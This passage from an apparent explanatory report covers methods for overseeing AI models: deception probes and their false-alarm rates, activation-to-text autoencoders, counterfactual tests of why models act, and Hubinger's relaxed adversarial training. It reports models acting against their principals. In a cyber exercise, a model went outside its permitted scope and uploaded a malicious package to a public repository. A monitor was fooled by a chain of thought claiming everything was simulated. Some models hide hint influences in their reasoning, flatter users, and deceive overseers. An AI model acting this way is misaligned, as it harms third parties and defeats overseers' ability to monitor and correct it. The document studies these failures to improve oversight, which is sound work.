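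The team also probed a different model from the one that had done the deceiving. They replayed Gemini's transcripts through GLM-4.7-Flash and probed GLM's activations. Any information about the deception in those activations came from the transcripts, which a black-box monitor could also have read. The experiment is therefore a fair test of probes as monitors that need little compute, but it can't test the main argument for probing, that a model's activations reveal information its outputs omit.

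### Why a high AUROC can mislead

AUROC is useful for comparing two probes on the same data, but even a near-perfect score of 0.979 is a poor guide to how a probe will perform in deployment. Deception is rare in ordinary use, and AUROC does not reflect how rare it is.

Suppose a model produces a million turns, of which 100 are deceptive, and a probe flags 57% of the deceptive turns and 2% of the others. The probe would flag 57 deceptive turns and nearly 20,000 harmless ones, so only about one in 350 flagged turns would be deceptive.

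The AUROC, which measures ranking, supports the same conclusion. An AUROC of 0.979 means that a deceptive turn scores higher than 97.9% of harmless turns on average. The remaining 2.1%, or about 21,000 in a million, rank above it.

A stricter threshold doesn't necessarily help. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the AgentDecept figures imply 19 true alarms and about 10,000 false ones, so fewer than one alarm in 500 would be real. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 2% to 1% halves the false alarms but loses two thirds of the true ones. For half of the alarms to be real at a detection rate of 57%, the false-alarm rate would have to be about 0.006%. Measuring a rate that low requires tens of thousands of harmless cases, and the AgentDecept test had 295 runs without false claims.

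### Probes as a first filter

An overseer who can't act on 20,000 alarms can still pass them to a slower and better check. Developers use probes this way in practice, mainly because a probe needs only a small calculation on activations the model has already computed to produce its answer.

The best-documented case involves detecting human misuse of a model rather than deception by the model itself. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's probes for detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, which informed the probes the company now runs on Gemini. The best ones did about as well as a language model asked to classify the same prompts, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

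The team then combined the probe with a language model. The system lets a prompt through if the probe's score is very low and treats it as an attack if the score is very high. It sends only the prompts with scores in between to the language model. One such combination had a lower error than the language model Gemini 2.5 Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars were wide enough that the ranking could change.

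In the invented example, the second check would process about 20,000 turns instead of a million. If it caught 90% of the deceptive ones and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, it would leave 51 true alarms and about 200 false ones, few enough for a small team to investigate. The 1% may be optimistic, because the probe had already flagged these harmless turns as suspicious. The 43 deceptive turns that the probe missed would never reach the second check, so a first filter should have a loose threshold. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the AgentDecept probe caught all 37 runs with false claims, which is consistent with a true detection rate of about 92% or more. At that false-alarm rate, the second check in the invented example would process about 50,000 turns.

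Probes that work in the laboratory can also fail on ordinary traffic. Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe that averages over tokens missed 99% of attacks inside very long prompts. For example, if a request of 20 tokens scores 6 per token and sits among 9,980 tokens that score −1, the average is about −0.99, so the probe misses the attack. The team instead scored windows of ten tokens and took the highest score. This cut the misses to 3%, with false alarms on 1.2% of harmless long prompts. Taking the highest score can also cause more false alarms, because a long prompt has more chances to produce a high score by accident. One variant that missed no attacks in long prompts flagged 82% of harmless ones.

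The chosen probe still missed 42% of attacks that another model had rewritten as stories to disguise them. The language models missed between 21% and 42%, so the probe's misses are partly due to the difficulty of the task.

### Turning activations into text

A probe can find only the concept its makers chose to look for. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to get round this by translating activations into English. The system consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study.

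The verbaliser receives a single activation vector, inserted into its prompt in place of a word, and writes a few short passages about it. The reconstructor must reproduce the original vector from this text alone. Training rewards the verbaliser for text that lets the reconstructor get close to the original, and teaches the reconstructor to make better use of the text. Early in training, the descriptions are uninformative and the reconstructions inaccurate, but Anthropic reports that both improve.

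The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖²) / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²),

where *ĥ* is the reconstruction and *h̄* is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1. The autoencoders in the paper reached 0.6 to 0.8.

Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee a true description, because this formula doesn't measure truth. Suppose the verbaliser wrote "a recipe for soup" whenever an activation concerned contract law, and the reconstructor learned to turn that phrase back into the original activation. The reconstruction would be excellent even though every description was false. In early experiments, some runs drifted into gibberish while their reconstruction scores went up. The team prevented this by first training both models on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which guessed what a language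 model would be attending to at that point in a text. This keeps the descriptions readable, but it may also carry Claude's guesses into them.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested the descriptions in five situations where they could tell what an activation ought to contain. The descriptions recovered more of it as training went on, though sometimes only slightly more, as on one task where the score rose from 83% to 86%. They also checked for a private code between the two models by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling them and translating them into French. Reconstruction got only a little worse, so the information doesn't depend on odd wording. This check wouldn't expose the soup code, because the French translation would still mention soup.

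To catch that kind of error, they had another model compare the descriptions with the text the studied model had been reading. False claims were common, and further training didn't make them rarer, but most were related to the text's subject. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the description might name a chronicle that the passage never mentioned. Claims about general themes were more often true than claims about details, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. Deleting true claims from a description worsened reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the pattern was too noisy to verify any single claim.

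All these checks concern what the model had read. An overseer wants to know what the model was thinking, and there is no text to compare that with, so the team treats the descriptions as leads to follow up by other means. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, and the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker. The researchers followed this lead and found faulty training examples, in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in its original language. They have also used the method to look for cases where a model recognizes a test without saying so, and to investigate a model with a planted goal.

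The verbaliser has two drawbacks as a monitor. It is itself a capable language model, so it may infer things from an activation that the original model never computed. A probe that only takes a weighted sum is much less able to do this. The verbaliser also writes about 500 tokens for each activation it describes, so running it on everything is impractical, but an overseer could run it on the few passages that a probe has flagged.

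### Decodable information and used information

A probe that works on new examples doesn't show that the model uses the information the probe detects. When a model summarises an e-mail, its activations may reveal the e-mail's language, the writer's likely profession and whether the writer is lying, but the summary might be the same without some of this information. A deception probe that fires during this task may be detecting the writer's lie rather than deception by the model.

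It can even be unclear which information a probe has decoded. Jayabahu built a game in which a model learns a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. A probe meant to detect the true bit was trained only on ally trials. In those trials the true bit and the answer the task calls for are always the same, so the labels can't determine which of them the probe tracks. On rival trials, where the two are opposites, the probe ranked the cases almost perfectly backwards, with an AUROC of 0.006 on a Gemma-2-9B model trained by reward to play the game.

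A second probe, trained on ally and rival trials together, scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the truth was still readable from them. An overseer who saw only the first probe's result might conclude that the model had learned to hide the truth from probes. The second probe had about twice as many examples, so separating the labels may not account for the whole gain. The prompt also states the bit outright, so the probe may only be reading a stored copy of it. As Jayabahu says, this establishes nothing about what the model believes or uses.

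One of the two main replies to such doubts is the control task, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) for the simpler problem of finding out whether activations encode parts of speech. They gave each word a random label, the same wherever the word appeared, and trained the probe to predict it. The labels have nothing to do with grammar, so success comes from the probe's own capacity to memorise. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the lesson for AI safety is that if selectivity is low, nobody can tell whether the probe found the concept or exploited something spurious.

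*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that control tasks give each word a fixed label, unlike real language, in which "love" can be a noun or a verb, and that the best way to solve such a task is pure memorising. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports a probe with about 94% accuracy on parts of speech and 74% on the random labels. That gap made it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. Activations differ from word to word, so a random label that depends only on the word can be partly read from them. The control task therefore lowers a probe's selectivity score for reading information that was in the activations.

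A better control tests for the specific shortcut the researcher is worried about. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which activations from a chain of thought will work when copied into another run. Activations from early in the chain work more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. To test for this, the researchers trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations at the same position. The real probes beat these by 0.26 to 0.28 in AUROC on average, and all 50 beat their controls, so they were using information besides position. For a deception probe, researchers could similarly shuffle labels among answers on the same topic, to check whether the probe has only learned which topics tend to produce lies.

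A control task can't show that the model uses the information, because it only compares probes. To test that, researchers have to change the activations and watch the model's behaviour. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did this with their autoencoder while Claude Opus 4.6 was finishing a rhyme. At the end of the first line, the autoencoder's description of the activations suggested that the model already planned to end the next line with "rabbit". They changed the description to mention a mouse instead, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's own activations at that point. When they made this change strong enough, "rabbit" disappeared and the line usually ended in "mouse" or "house". This worked about half the time, and some of the lines were garbled.

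Since the edited text contained the word "mouse", the push might just have made mouse-related words more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asked for an odd number, while the background instructions said that even numbers earned a reward. Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The team changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and pushed the activations accordingly. The model then gave odd numbers more often than after a random push. The edit specified no particular number, so it probably altered how the model represented the reward. But the effect was fragile, and the team could not reproduce the set-up through the public version of the model.

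A successful intervention is the best evidence that a representation matters to behaviour, although a strong intervention can also put the model into a state it would never otherwise reach. A failed intervention is harder to interpret, because the model may hold the same information in several places. Boxo and colleagues found a direction that encodes deception, removed it from the activations, trained a new probe on what remained, and repeated this until the probes found no more. They counted about 20 such directions in one small model and nearly 100 in two larger ones. An overseer who deletes one direction and sees no change in behaviour can't conclude that the model doesn't use the information, since it may be using another direction. With so many directions, it is also unclear whether they all encode the same thing.

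## Counterfactual tests: changing one thing and comparing behaviour

When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in a description of a model's activations, the model gave odd numbers more often. This was evidence about why it had been giving even numbers. Counterfactual tests can provide the same kind of evidence about how any part of a model's situation affects its behaviour.

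Overseers often need to know why a model acted, because the remedy depends on the cause. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's files. If it misread an ambiguous instruction, someone can reword it. If the agent deletes files that would expose its mistakes, the developer should probably stop using it. The log looks the same in both cases, and asking the agent helps only if it knows why it acted and is honest.

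Changing one thing and keeping the rest fixed is the usual way to find a cause, and it works unusually well on language models. A tester can run the same model on the same task a hundred times with a change and a hundred without it, and the model keeps no memory of earlier runs. A medical trial has to compare different people, because a patient can't both take a drug and not take it. The tester also doesn't have to trust what the model says about itself or understand its activations.

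In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) asked Google's Gemma-3-27B to explain a program containing a function called randomNum(max, min). Given the numbers 10 and 2, the function returns a whole number from 2 to 11. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 answers, typically giving it as 2 to 9. When the researchers renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the mistake in only 1 of 30, so the original names had misled it. The team automated this kind of work by having one language model look through another's answers for surprising behaviour, then run 5 to 15 such experiments on each case, at a cost of one or two dollars.

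They also checked whether reading activations could replace the experiment. Claude Opus 4.8 read a transcript and predicted whether a given edit would change Gemma's behaviour, with an AUROC of 0.814. When it also had a verbaliser of the kind Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built, its AUROC was 0.808, and two other activation-reading tools did no better. The tools' output nearly always mentioned both the edited feature and the behaviour, but the verbaliser's output stated the causal link between them for only three of 479 edits that changed the behaviour.

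### Measuring an effect

The effect of a change on a behaviour *B* is the difference between two probabilities:

effect = P(*B* in the original situation) − P(*B* in the altered situation).

For Gemma's mistake, the estimated difference is 26/30 − 1/30, or 83 percentage points. The standard error is √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂], where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two observed rates and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of runs. Here the standard error is about 7 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 70 to 97 points.

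A tester can learn very little about smaller effects from a single run of each version. A model that randomly cuts corners in a quarter of its runs will give different results in 37.5% of pairs (2 × 0.25 × 0.75), even if the two prompts are identical.

In the earlier example of a note about a supervisor, the overseer might run each of 200 tasks once without the note and once with it, and get the following outcomes.

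| | Cuts corners with the note | Does not cut corners with the note |
|---|---|---|
| Cuts corners without the note | 30 | 28 |
| Does not cut corners without the note | 8 | 134 |

The model cuts corners on 58 tasks without the note (29%) and on 38 with it (19%), so the note reduces corner-cutting by 10 percentage points. The model behaved the same way both times on 164 tasks, which cancel out in the comparison. The uncertainty comes mainly from the other 36, of which 28 had corner-cutting only without the note and 8 only with it. The standard error for paired tasks is √[28 + 8 − (28 − 8)²/200]/200, or 2.9 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 4 to 16 points. Two separate sets of 200 tasks with the same rates would have given a wider interval, about 2 to 18 points, because one set might have contained more tempting tasks than the other.

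An average change of 10 points could mean a small change on every task or a large one on a few. To tell these apart, the overseer has to run each task many times. Karvonen and colleagues used 30 answers per version. Even with that many, if a behaviour occurs half the time, an edit with no effect will still move the measured rate by more than 15 points in about a quarter of comparisons. The team therefore counted an edit as effective only if it moved the rate by at least 50 points, counted it as ineffective if it moved the rate by at most 15, and left out everything in between.

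### Where to intervene

The input is the easiest thing to change. A tester can plant a hint, change who is asking, or add a reward for finishing the task. Karvonen and colleagues investigated a model that had helped an employee bypass safety review and legal oversight, and traced this behaviour to a line in its background instructions that told it to be "direct, honest, and bold". Changing such a line and comparing the model's behaviour measures the line's total effect, but doesn't reveal how the effect arises inside the model.

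Changing only one thing is also hard. An added sentence makes the prompt longer, may alter its tone, and may look like part of a test. A sensible control is to add an equally long sentence about something irrelevant. Karvonen and colleagues filtered out edits that changed several things at once. They also excluded behaviour that shifts with almost any rewording, such as whether a story's heroine is named Sarah or Anna.

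A tester can instead leave the input alone and change the written reasoning. The tester cuts the chain of thought at some point, adds or rewrites a sentence, and lets the model continue from there. If the answer changes, it depended on the written reasoning. If no edit changes the answer, the answer was probably already settled and the reasoning only justified it. The drawback is that the model has to continue from words it might never have written, and it can treat an inserted conclusion as an instruction.

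Resampling avoids this problem. The tester lets the model continue many times from the same point, without editing anything, then compares the runs in which it wrote a certain sentence next with those in which it didn't. Since only chance decides which sentence comes next, this is close to a randomised trial. But if the model writes the sentence only once in a thousand runs, the tester will need a very large number of runs.

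The remaining option is to change the activations. Steering, as in the reward experiment, tests whether a particular representation affects behaviour. Copying uses two runs. The tester saves the activations from the original prompt at one layer and one token, then runs the altered prompt and overwrites the activations at the same place with the saved ones. The share of the effect that this restores is

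(P<sub>copied</sub> − P<sub>altered</sub>) / (P<sub>original</sub> − P<sub>altered</sub>).

If a behaviour occurs in 80% of original runs, 20% of altered runs and 65% of altered runs with activations copied from the original run at one place in the model, copying has restored 75% of the effect, so that place carries most of the information that matters. Editing the prompt alone can't locate this information. However, the activations everywhere else still come from the altered prompt, so the model is in a mixed state that neither prompt would produce. The shares restored at different places also needn't add up to 100%, because the model may hold several copies of the same information.

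### Checking a model's account of itself

Once testers have measured what caused a model's answer, they can compare the model's own explanation with that cause. Turpin, Michael and colleagues did this in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions, preceded by worked examples in which the right answer was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on the new questions. Their written reasoning contained justifications for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the pattern. In another version, the prompt suggested a wrong answer, and GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points.

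Reasoning models, which are trained with rewards to think at length before answering, do somewhat better. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic tested them with six kinds of hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours one option. When adding a hint switched the model's answer to the hinted one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time.

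The same mismatch occurs without planted hints. Karvonen and colleagues describe a test in which Qwen3-8B had to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. The model picked *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, every time and gave its popularity as the reason. When the researchers moved the show to the end of the list, the model picked it in only 4 of 30 answers.

An acknowledgement rate means little without the matching false-alarm rate. In one of Karvonen and colleagues' tests, a user describes a quarrel, says who they think was in the wrong, and asks for a verdict. The model's verdict always agreed with the user, but in half the cases it would have been the same without the user's opinion. When the researchers asked Qwen3.5-397B why it had reached its verdict, it never cited the opinion, whereas Claude Opus 4.8, reading the same transcripts, always did.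 Opus therefore identified every verdict that the opinion had changed, but its false-alarm rate was also 100%, so its answers were no more informative than Qwen's.

Hint tests are also informative only when the hint changes the model's answer. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that hints sway stronger models less often, so the tests yield fewer usable cases for the models overseers most want to test.

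### Explanations as predictions

Mayne and colleagues use a broader test, called counterfactual simulatability. It measures whether an explanation helps an observer predict what the model will do in a slightly different case. The observer sees a question, the model's answer and a related question, and predicts the model's answer to the related one. The observer then predicts again after reading the model's explanation. If *A*₀ is the observer's accuracy without the explanation and *A*₁ the accuracy with it, the normalised gain is

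(*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

If the explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 79%, it has removed 9 of the 30 points of error, a normalised gain of 30%.

The team gave 18 models short descriptions of cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might resign, and asked for one of two answers. The related question used another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Five other language models acted as observers. Explanations from all 18 models helped the observers, with normalised gains of 11% to 37%. Some of the remaining error comes from the models' own randomness, so even a perfect observer could have reached only about 78% for Qwen3-32B, which scored 36%.

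But for between 5% and 15% of the explanations, all five observers made the wrong prediction. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on into four men instead of swerving into four women, and cited a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men.

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one written by a model that came from another family but had given the same answer. The normalised gain fell by only 2 to 4 points, from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models. The researchers see the difference as evidence that models know something about themselves that outsiders don't. They may be right, since it appears in all five families. But roughly nine tenths of the benefit came from reading any competent explanation of the answer, and an overseer could get that without relying on the model to be honest.

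A month earlier, Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, had also found gains, using yes-or-no questions and older models such as GPT-4. Explanations raised the accuracy of a weak language model acting as the observer by about 30 points, and that of a stronger one by about 15. Part of this gain may come from observers being more willing to guess when they have an explanation. Without explanations, the weak observer was right only 41% of the time on one set of questions, below the 50% expected from random guessing, apparently because it could decline to answer.

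Hong and Roth also tested 28 people, and their results are more worrying. Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 15 more correct predictions in 700, which could be chance, but participants' average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 on a five-point scale. Some participants changed a correct prediction to a wrong one because of a persuasive detail that had no bearing on the model's next answer.

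In August, Karvonen and colleagues reported that explanations from two Qwen models did not help any of five observer models judge whether a certain edit would change some odd behaviour in a transcript. The observers ranged from Gemma-3-12B to Claude Opus 4.8, and most of the transcripts came from real users' conversations.

These results can all be true because the tasks differ. Each patient description in the February study lists about ten features and allows two answers, so an explanation that names the decisive feature makes the right prediction much easier. The August transcripts are often long and contain many possible causes. Karvonen and colleagues also chose the cases because the behaviour was unexpected, and their ineffective edits were all ideas that a capable investigator had thought worth testing. Many of the behaviours were mistakes, and a model that could identify the word "max"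 as misleading would probably not have made the mistake.

The baselines also differ. Mayne and colleagues' observers saw only a bare answer before they read the explanation, while the August observers had already read the model's full response, so an explanation had to add more to be useful to them. Strong observers did well from the transcript alone, and Hong and Roth likewise found smaller gains for the stronger observer. Explanations therefore seem useful for learning roughly how a model makes routine decisions, but they are much less reliable for finding out why it did something strange, which is usually what an overseer wants to know.

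Developers could try to train models to give better explanations. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, rewarded models for reasoning that let an observer predict their answers to altered questions. When a model's reasoning hid the influence of a planted hint, the model rewrote the reasoning to admit that influence and was trained on the new version. Performance was scored as the geometric mean of the detection rate and one minus the false-alarm rate, so a model that always denied or always admitted a hint's influence would score poorly. The score rose by 35 points on questions with planted hints.

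On general questions without hints, training raised the observer's accuracy by only 2 points. Hase and Potts made these questions deliberately hard by keeping only those on which the model and the observer disagreed about the right answer. But the training also failed to carry over to hints against an option rather than for one. The model seems to have learned to report one kind of influence without getting much better at explaining itself in general.

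Karvonen and colleagues trained their Qwen models on explanations from thousands of investigations. The trained models' explanations helped weak observers but misled strong ones. The models predicted with great confidence that specific edits would change the behaviour, and these predictions were often wrong.

The models did better when trained to give a yes-or-no answer on whether an edit would matter. They came within 0.03 AUROC of Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same transcripts. However, a different model trained on the same data predicted the first model's behaviour just as well, so in this setting there was no sign of the self-knowledge that Mayne and colleagues reported. Where it is possible to run the altered prompt, doing so is better than asking the model.

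### Rerunning a real incident

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described how Claude models broke into the real systems of three organisations. The models were doing exercises that required them to attack a practice target and retrieve a secret piece of text. Their instructions said they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them connected. In this first account, from July, Anthropic treated the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that the internet they could see was a simulation.

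In September, Anthropic published a longer assessment that changed this view, partly because of counterfactual tests. The investigators cut each transcript shortly before a harmful action, altered the evidence or the reasoning, and let the model continue many times. They used another model to judge whether the tested model still took the action.

The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it. The investigators went back to the point where the model was about to commit to this plan and added signs that the target was real, such as genuine certificate information. The share of runs in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it still went on to act outside its sandbox in about 45% of runs. Only an unambiguous statement that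 the host was live on the public internet stopped the upload by the original route, and the model still looked for a simulated route in 22% of those runs.

Anthropic also tried reminding the model that only the systems named in the task were in scope. The reminder stopped the model in 90% of runs when it came directly before the next action, but in only 40% when three of the model's own turns came in between. Anthropic suspects the model carried on partly because it had already started.

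Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, had recognised its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. When the investigators added a registration record showing that the company had existed for years, the model still accessed the target in 67% of runs, down from 69%. Information about permission had a much larger effect. A banner forbidding access cut the share to 23%, and most of that access was harmless reading. An explicit note from the operator cut it to zero.

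The third model, an internal research model, had stopped on its own when it recognised a company's name. When the investigators reran the transcript from the same point, it stopped in only 5.5% of runs, and with an invented company name it never stopped. They also inserted sentences into its reasoning. It stopped in every run when the sentence said that the situation was real, in none when it said that the situation was simulated, and in 14% when the sentence was neutral. The result for the neutral sentence, which served as a control, suggests that interrupting the reasoning may have a small effect of its own.

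Anthropic ran a similar comparison on one of its language-model monitors. The monitor flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when the transcript included the model's chain of thought, and about 50% when investigators removed it. The monitor, like the model, had accepted the claim in the chain of thought that everything was simulated.

Anthropic concluded that the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and that they were willing to risk harm to finish a task. The tests support the second conclusion well for Mythos 5, since it went ahead just as often after admitting that the target might be real. They don't establish what the model believed, and Anthropic found no sign that it was knowingly dishonest in its reasoning.

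The replays also had flaws. They reran only part of each transcript, so where the earlier part already contained harmful actions, the model may have been continuing that pattern. In the longer replays, another Claude model made up the outside systems' replies. Anthropic says it trusts the models' reasoning and their answers to questions more than these experiments, because researchers have more practice interpreting the former. This ranking is odd, because the company also regrets having relied on Claude's statements in July.

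### Limits of a controlled change

Changing one feature of a case may produce a case that never occurs in reality. Mayne and colleagues applied an earlier method, which edits one concept at a time, to descriptions of breast cancer patients, and it produced medically inconsistent patients. A model's reaction to an impossible patient is a poor guide to how it treats real ones. Mayne and colleagues instead pair cases from real data, which avoids this problem, but if the paired cases differ in two features, the comparison can't show which one mattered.

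Causes can also combine. With both original names, Gemma made its mistake in about 87% of answers. Renaming only "max" cut this to about 17%, and renaming only "min" cut it to about 7%. These reductions of 70 and 80 points add up to far more than 87 because the mistake depended mostly on having both names together. Causes are more dangerous for an overseer when either one is enough to produce the behaviour. Suppose a model hides an error if it faces being shut down or losing a reward, and both conditions hold. Removing either one changes nothing, so a tester who varies them one at a time will wrongly rule out both. Testing every combination avoids this, but ten factors have 1,024 combinations, and testing each one 30 times would take more than 30,000 runs.

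A cause found in one setting may not apply in another. Karvonen and colleagues investigated a model that replaced a user's data with a sine wave when converting a program to MATLAB. They tested other requests and found the same behaviour in other MATLAB prompts, but never with R or JavaScript. Without these follow-up tests, the finding would have covered only one conversation. Anthropic's three models also reacted differently to evidence that their targets were real, so a result for one model may not hold for its successor.

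Finally, someone has to think of the right change, as with the "incidentally" model, and be able to make it. Some possible causes can't be changed in isolation. For example, a tester can add or remove signs of a test, but can't directly change a model's unspoken suspicion that it is being tested.

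## One combined procedure: inspection built into adversarial training

Adversarial searches, probes and counterfactual tests each leave gaps, and some researchers have tried to close them by combining the methods in one training procedure. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, laid the groundwork in 2018. He thought adversarial training, verification and transparency might help guarantee that a model would never use its intelligence to do something catastrophic, even if it still made ordinary mistakes.

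Adversarial training can leave failures undiscovered, however long it runs. Christiano imagines a search that takes 2<sup>*N*</sup> seconds to find the *N*th failure. It would find about 25 failures in a year. Wide deployment might run the model a thousand times as much as the search did, which would expose about ten more.

Verification means proving that no input makes the model misbehave. Proofs about large networks are hard, and they first require an exact definition of misbehaviour. Writing that definition seemed to Christiano to be the worse obstacle.

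Transparency means looking inside the model for conditions under which it would fail. Christiano thought this was feasible for the failures he cared about most, because training makes a model intelligent only at things it does during training. If the model later uses its intelligence to do harm, it must use machinery that also ran during training, so an overseer can look for that machinery while the model handles ordinary data.

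He expected the techniques to work better together. An overseer who sees from a model's internals how it might fail can write training examples for that case without waiting for an adversary to find it.

### Describing inputs that nobody can produce

Evan Hubinger turned this idea into a procedure while working at OpenAI with Christiano's guidance. His *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019) begins with failures that testers cannot trigger. For example, a model could behave well until its input contains the factors of RSA-2048, a very large number whose factors nobody has published. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but testers can't produce them. Somebody may publish them one day, and the model would then receive them in real use. A model might also behave well until 2030. Testers can write a false date into a prompt, but a model that checks for signs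 of a test may detect other details that don't match.

Hubinger therefore relaxes the adversary's task, so that it only has to describe a class of inputs. He calls such a description a pseudo-input.

1. The adversary proposes a description *α*, such as "the input contains the factors of RSA-2048".

2. The overseer estimates how likely an input in real use is to fit the description.

3. The overseer inspects the model and estimates how likely it would be to act unacceptably on an input that fits. Honest mistakes count as acceptable, and so does doing nothing.

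4. The training process multiplies the two estimates, adds the product to the model's loss as a penalty, and adjusts the model to reduce it. Then the adversary looks for a new description.

The overseer here is a person who can consult the model itself, which Hubinger calls an amplified version of the model. He approximates the probability of unacceptable behaviour in deployment as

P(*C*(*M*, *x*) | *x* ∼ deploy) ≈ max<sub>*α* ∈ *X*pseudo</sub> P(*α*(*x*) | *x* ∼ deploy) · P(*C*(*M*, *x*) | *α*(*x*), *x* ∼ deploy).

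*C*(*M*, *x*) means that the model *M* acts unacceptably on the input *x*, "*x* ∼ deploy" means that *x* comes from real use, and *X*<sub>pseudo</sub> is the set of allowed descriptions. The penalty is the right-hand side, where *α* is the description the adversary chose and the probabilities are the overseer's estimates.

Suppose 2% of real inputs ask a model to make a payment that no human will review, and the overseer estimates a 5% chance that the model would act unacceptably on such an input. The product is 0.02 × 0.05, or 0.001. Suppose also that one input in a million contains the factors of RSA-2048, and the estimated chance of misbehaviour on those inputs is 90%. Their product is 0.0000009, so the adversary should choose the payments, and the penalty is 0.001. If training cuts the 5% to 0.1%, the penalty falls to 0.00002, which is still larger than the product for the RSA inputs.

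So a rare trigger adds almost nothing to the penalty, even if its effects would be disastrous. Hubinger notes that the formula could weight unacceptable actions by how bad they are. With that weighting, a failure on the RSA input would rank first if it did as much damage as 10,000 bad payments.

The product cannot exceed the true probability of misbehaviour, because it counts only the failures that fit one description. The description "any input" would give the exact answer, but the overseer would then have to know the model's overall failure rate, which was the original problem. A good description is narrow enough for the overseer to judge and broad enough to include most of the failures.

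Descriptions don't help much with a model that misbehaves at random. Here Hubinger starts by assuming that all failure rates are equally likely. After *n* acceptable steps in training, the chance of at least one unacceptable step in *m* steps of use is then *m*/(*m* + *n* + 1). With a million clean training steps, that is about 1% for 10,000 steps of use and about 50% for a million. If it takes two failures to do serious damage, the 1% falls to roughly 0.01%. Like the rule of three, the calculation holds only if training and use are similar.

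### The part that depends on inspection

Nearly all the difficulty is in estimating what the model would do. This is a counterfactual question, but when nobody can produce the input, the overseer can't answer it by comparing runs and has to work it out from the model's internals.

Hubinger makes this slightly easier by having the overseer distrust the model by default. An opaque model gets a high estimate, and so a high penalty, even if nobody has found anything wrong with it. The overseer lowers the estimate only when it can see enough of the model to be sure it would notice any unacceptable behaviour. This works only if some model is both readable enough to satisfy the overseer and about as capable as the unreadable alternatives. Hubinger regards this as the most critical condition and says the approach has little chance if no such model exists.

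He suggests that developers could get a readable model by studying a finished network, by rewarding readability during training, or by choosing a more readable design from the start. *Transparency Trichotomy* examines how each approach could go wrong under pressure. An inspection of a finished network is about as easy to fool as the people doing it. Rewarding readability during training favours whatever scores well on the chosen measure, and nobody has a measure that captures real understanding. Even a readable design can mislead. In one experiment with evolved electronic circuits, a logic gate unconnected to the rest was necessary because the circuit relied on a physical effect that its diagram didn't show.

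Nobody appears to have trained a large model on Hubinger's full penalty. Later work took up parts of it.

### Checking for something simpler than deception

In an agenda from around 2020, Hubinger proposed that the overseer check for a simpler property that rules out deception, because an overseer who checks for deception itself has to outwit the model. He called this acceptability verification. His main candidate for the property was myopia, which here means that a model cares only about its current output. A myopic model has no reason to behave well now for the sake of an opportunity later.

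The scheme depends on a model having to lose its myopia before it can become deceptive. There would then be a period when the model is no longer myopic but isn't yet trying to fool anyone. An overseer who noticed the change during this period could still trust what the inspection showed, and the penalty could push the model back toward myopia.

This works only if every path to deception crosses the buffer and no single training step jumps over it. The overseer must correctly judge whether a non-deceptive model has the property, and the penalty must push a model inside the buffer away from deception. The requirement also must not reduce capability too much or make training much harder, or developers will not use it.

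Hubinger explicitly excludes clumsy deception from the buffer. If a model is already trying to deceive the overseer but doing it badly, the easiest way to reduce the penalty may be to deceive better. The overseer would then see the warning signal appear and vanish, as if training had fixed the problem. Catching a weak model's obvious attempts could also mislead the overseer into expecting that there will always be time to react, when a more capable model might hide its deception from the first step.

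Hubinger never finished the agenda, and his views had changed by the time others posted it. Whether real training runs have such a buffer is still an open question.

### Changing the activations instead of the input

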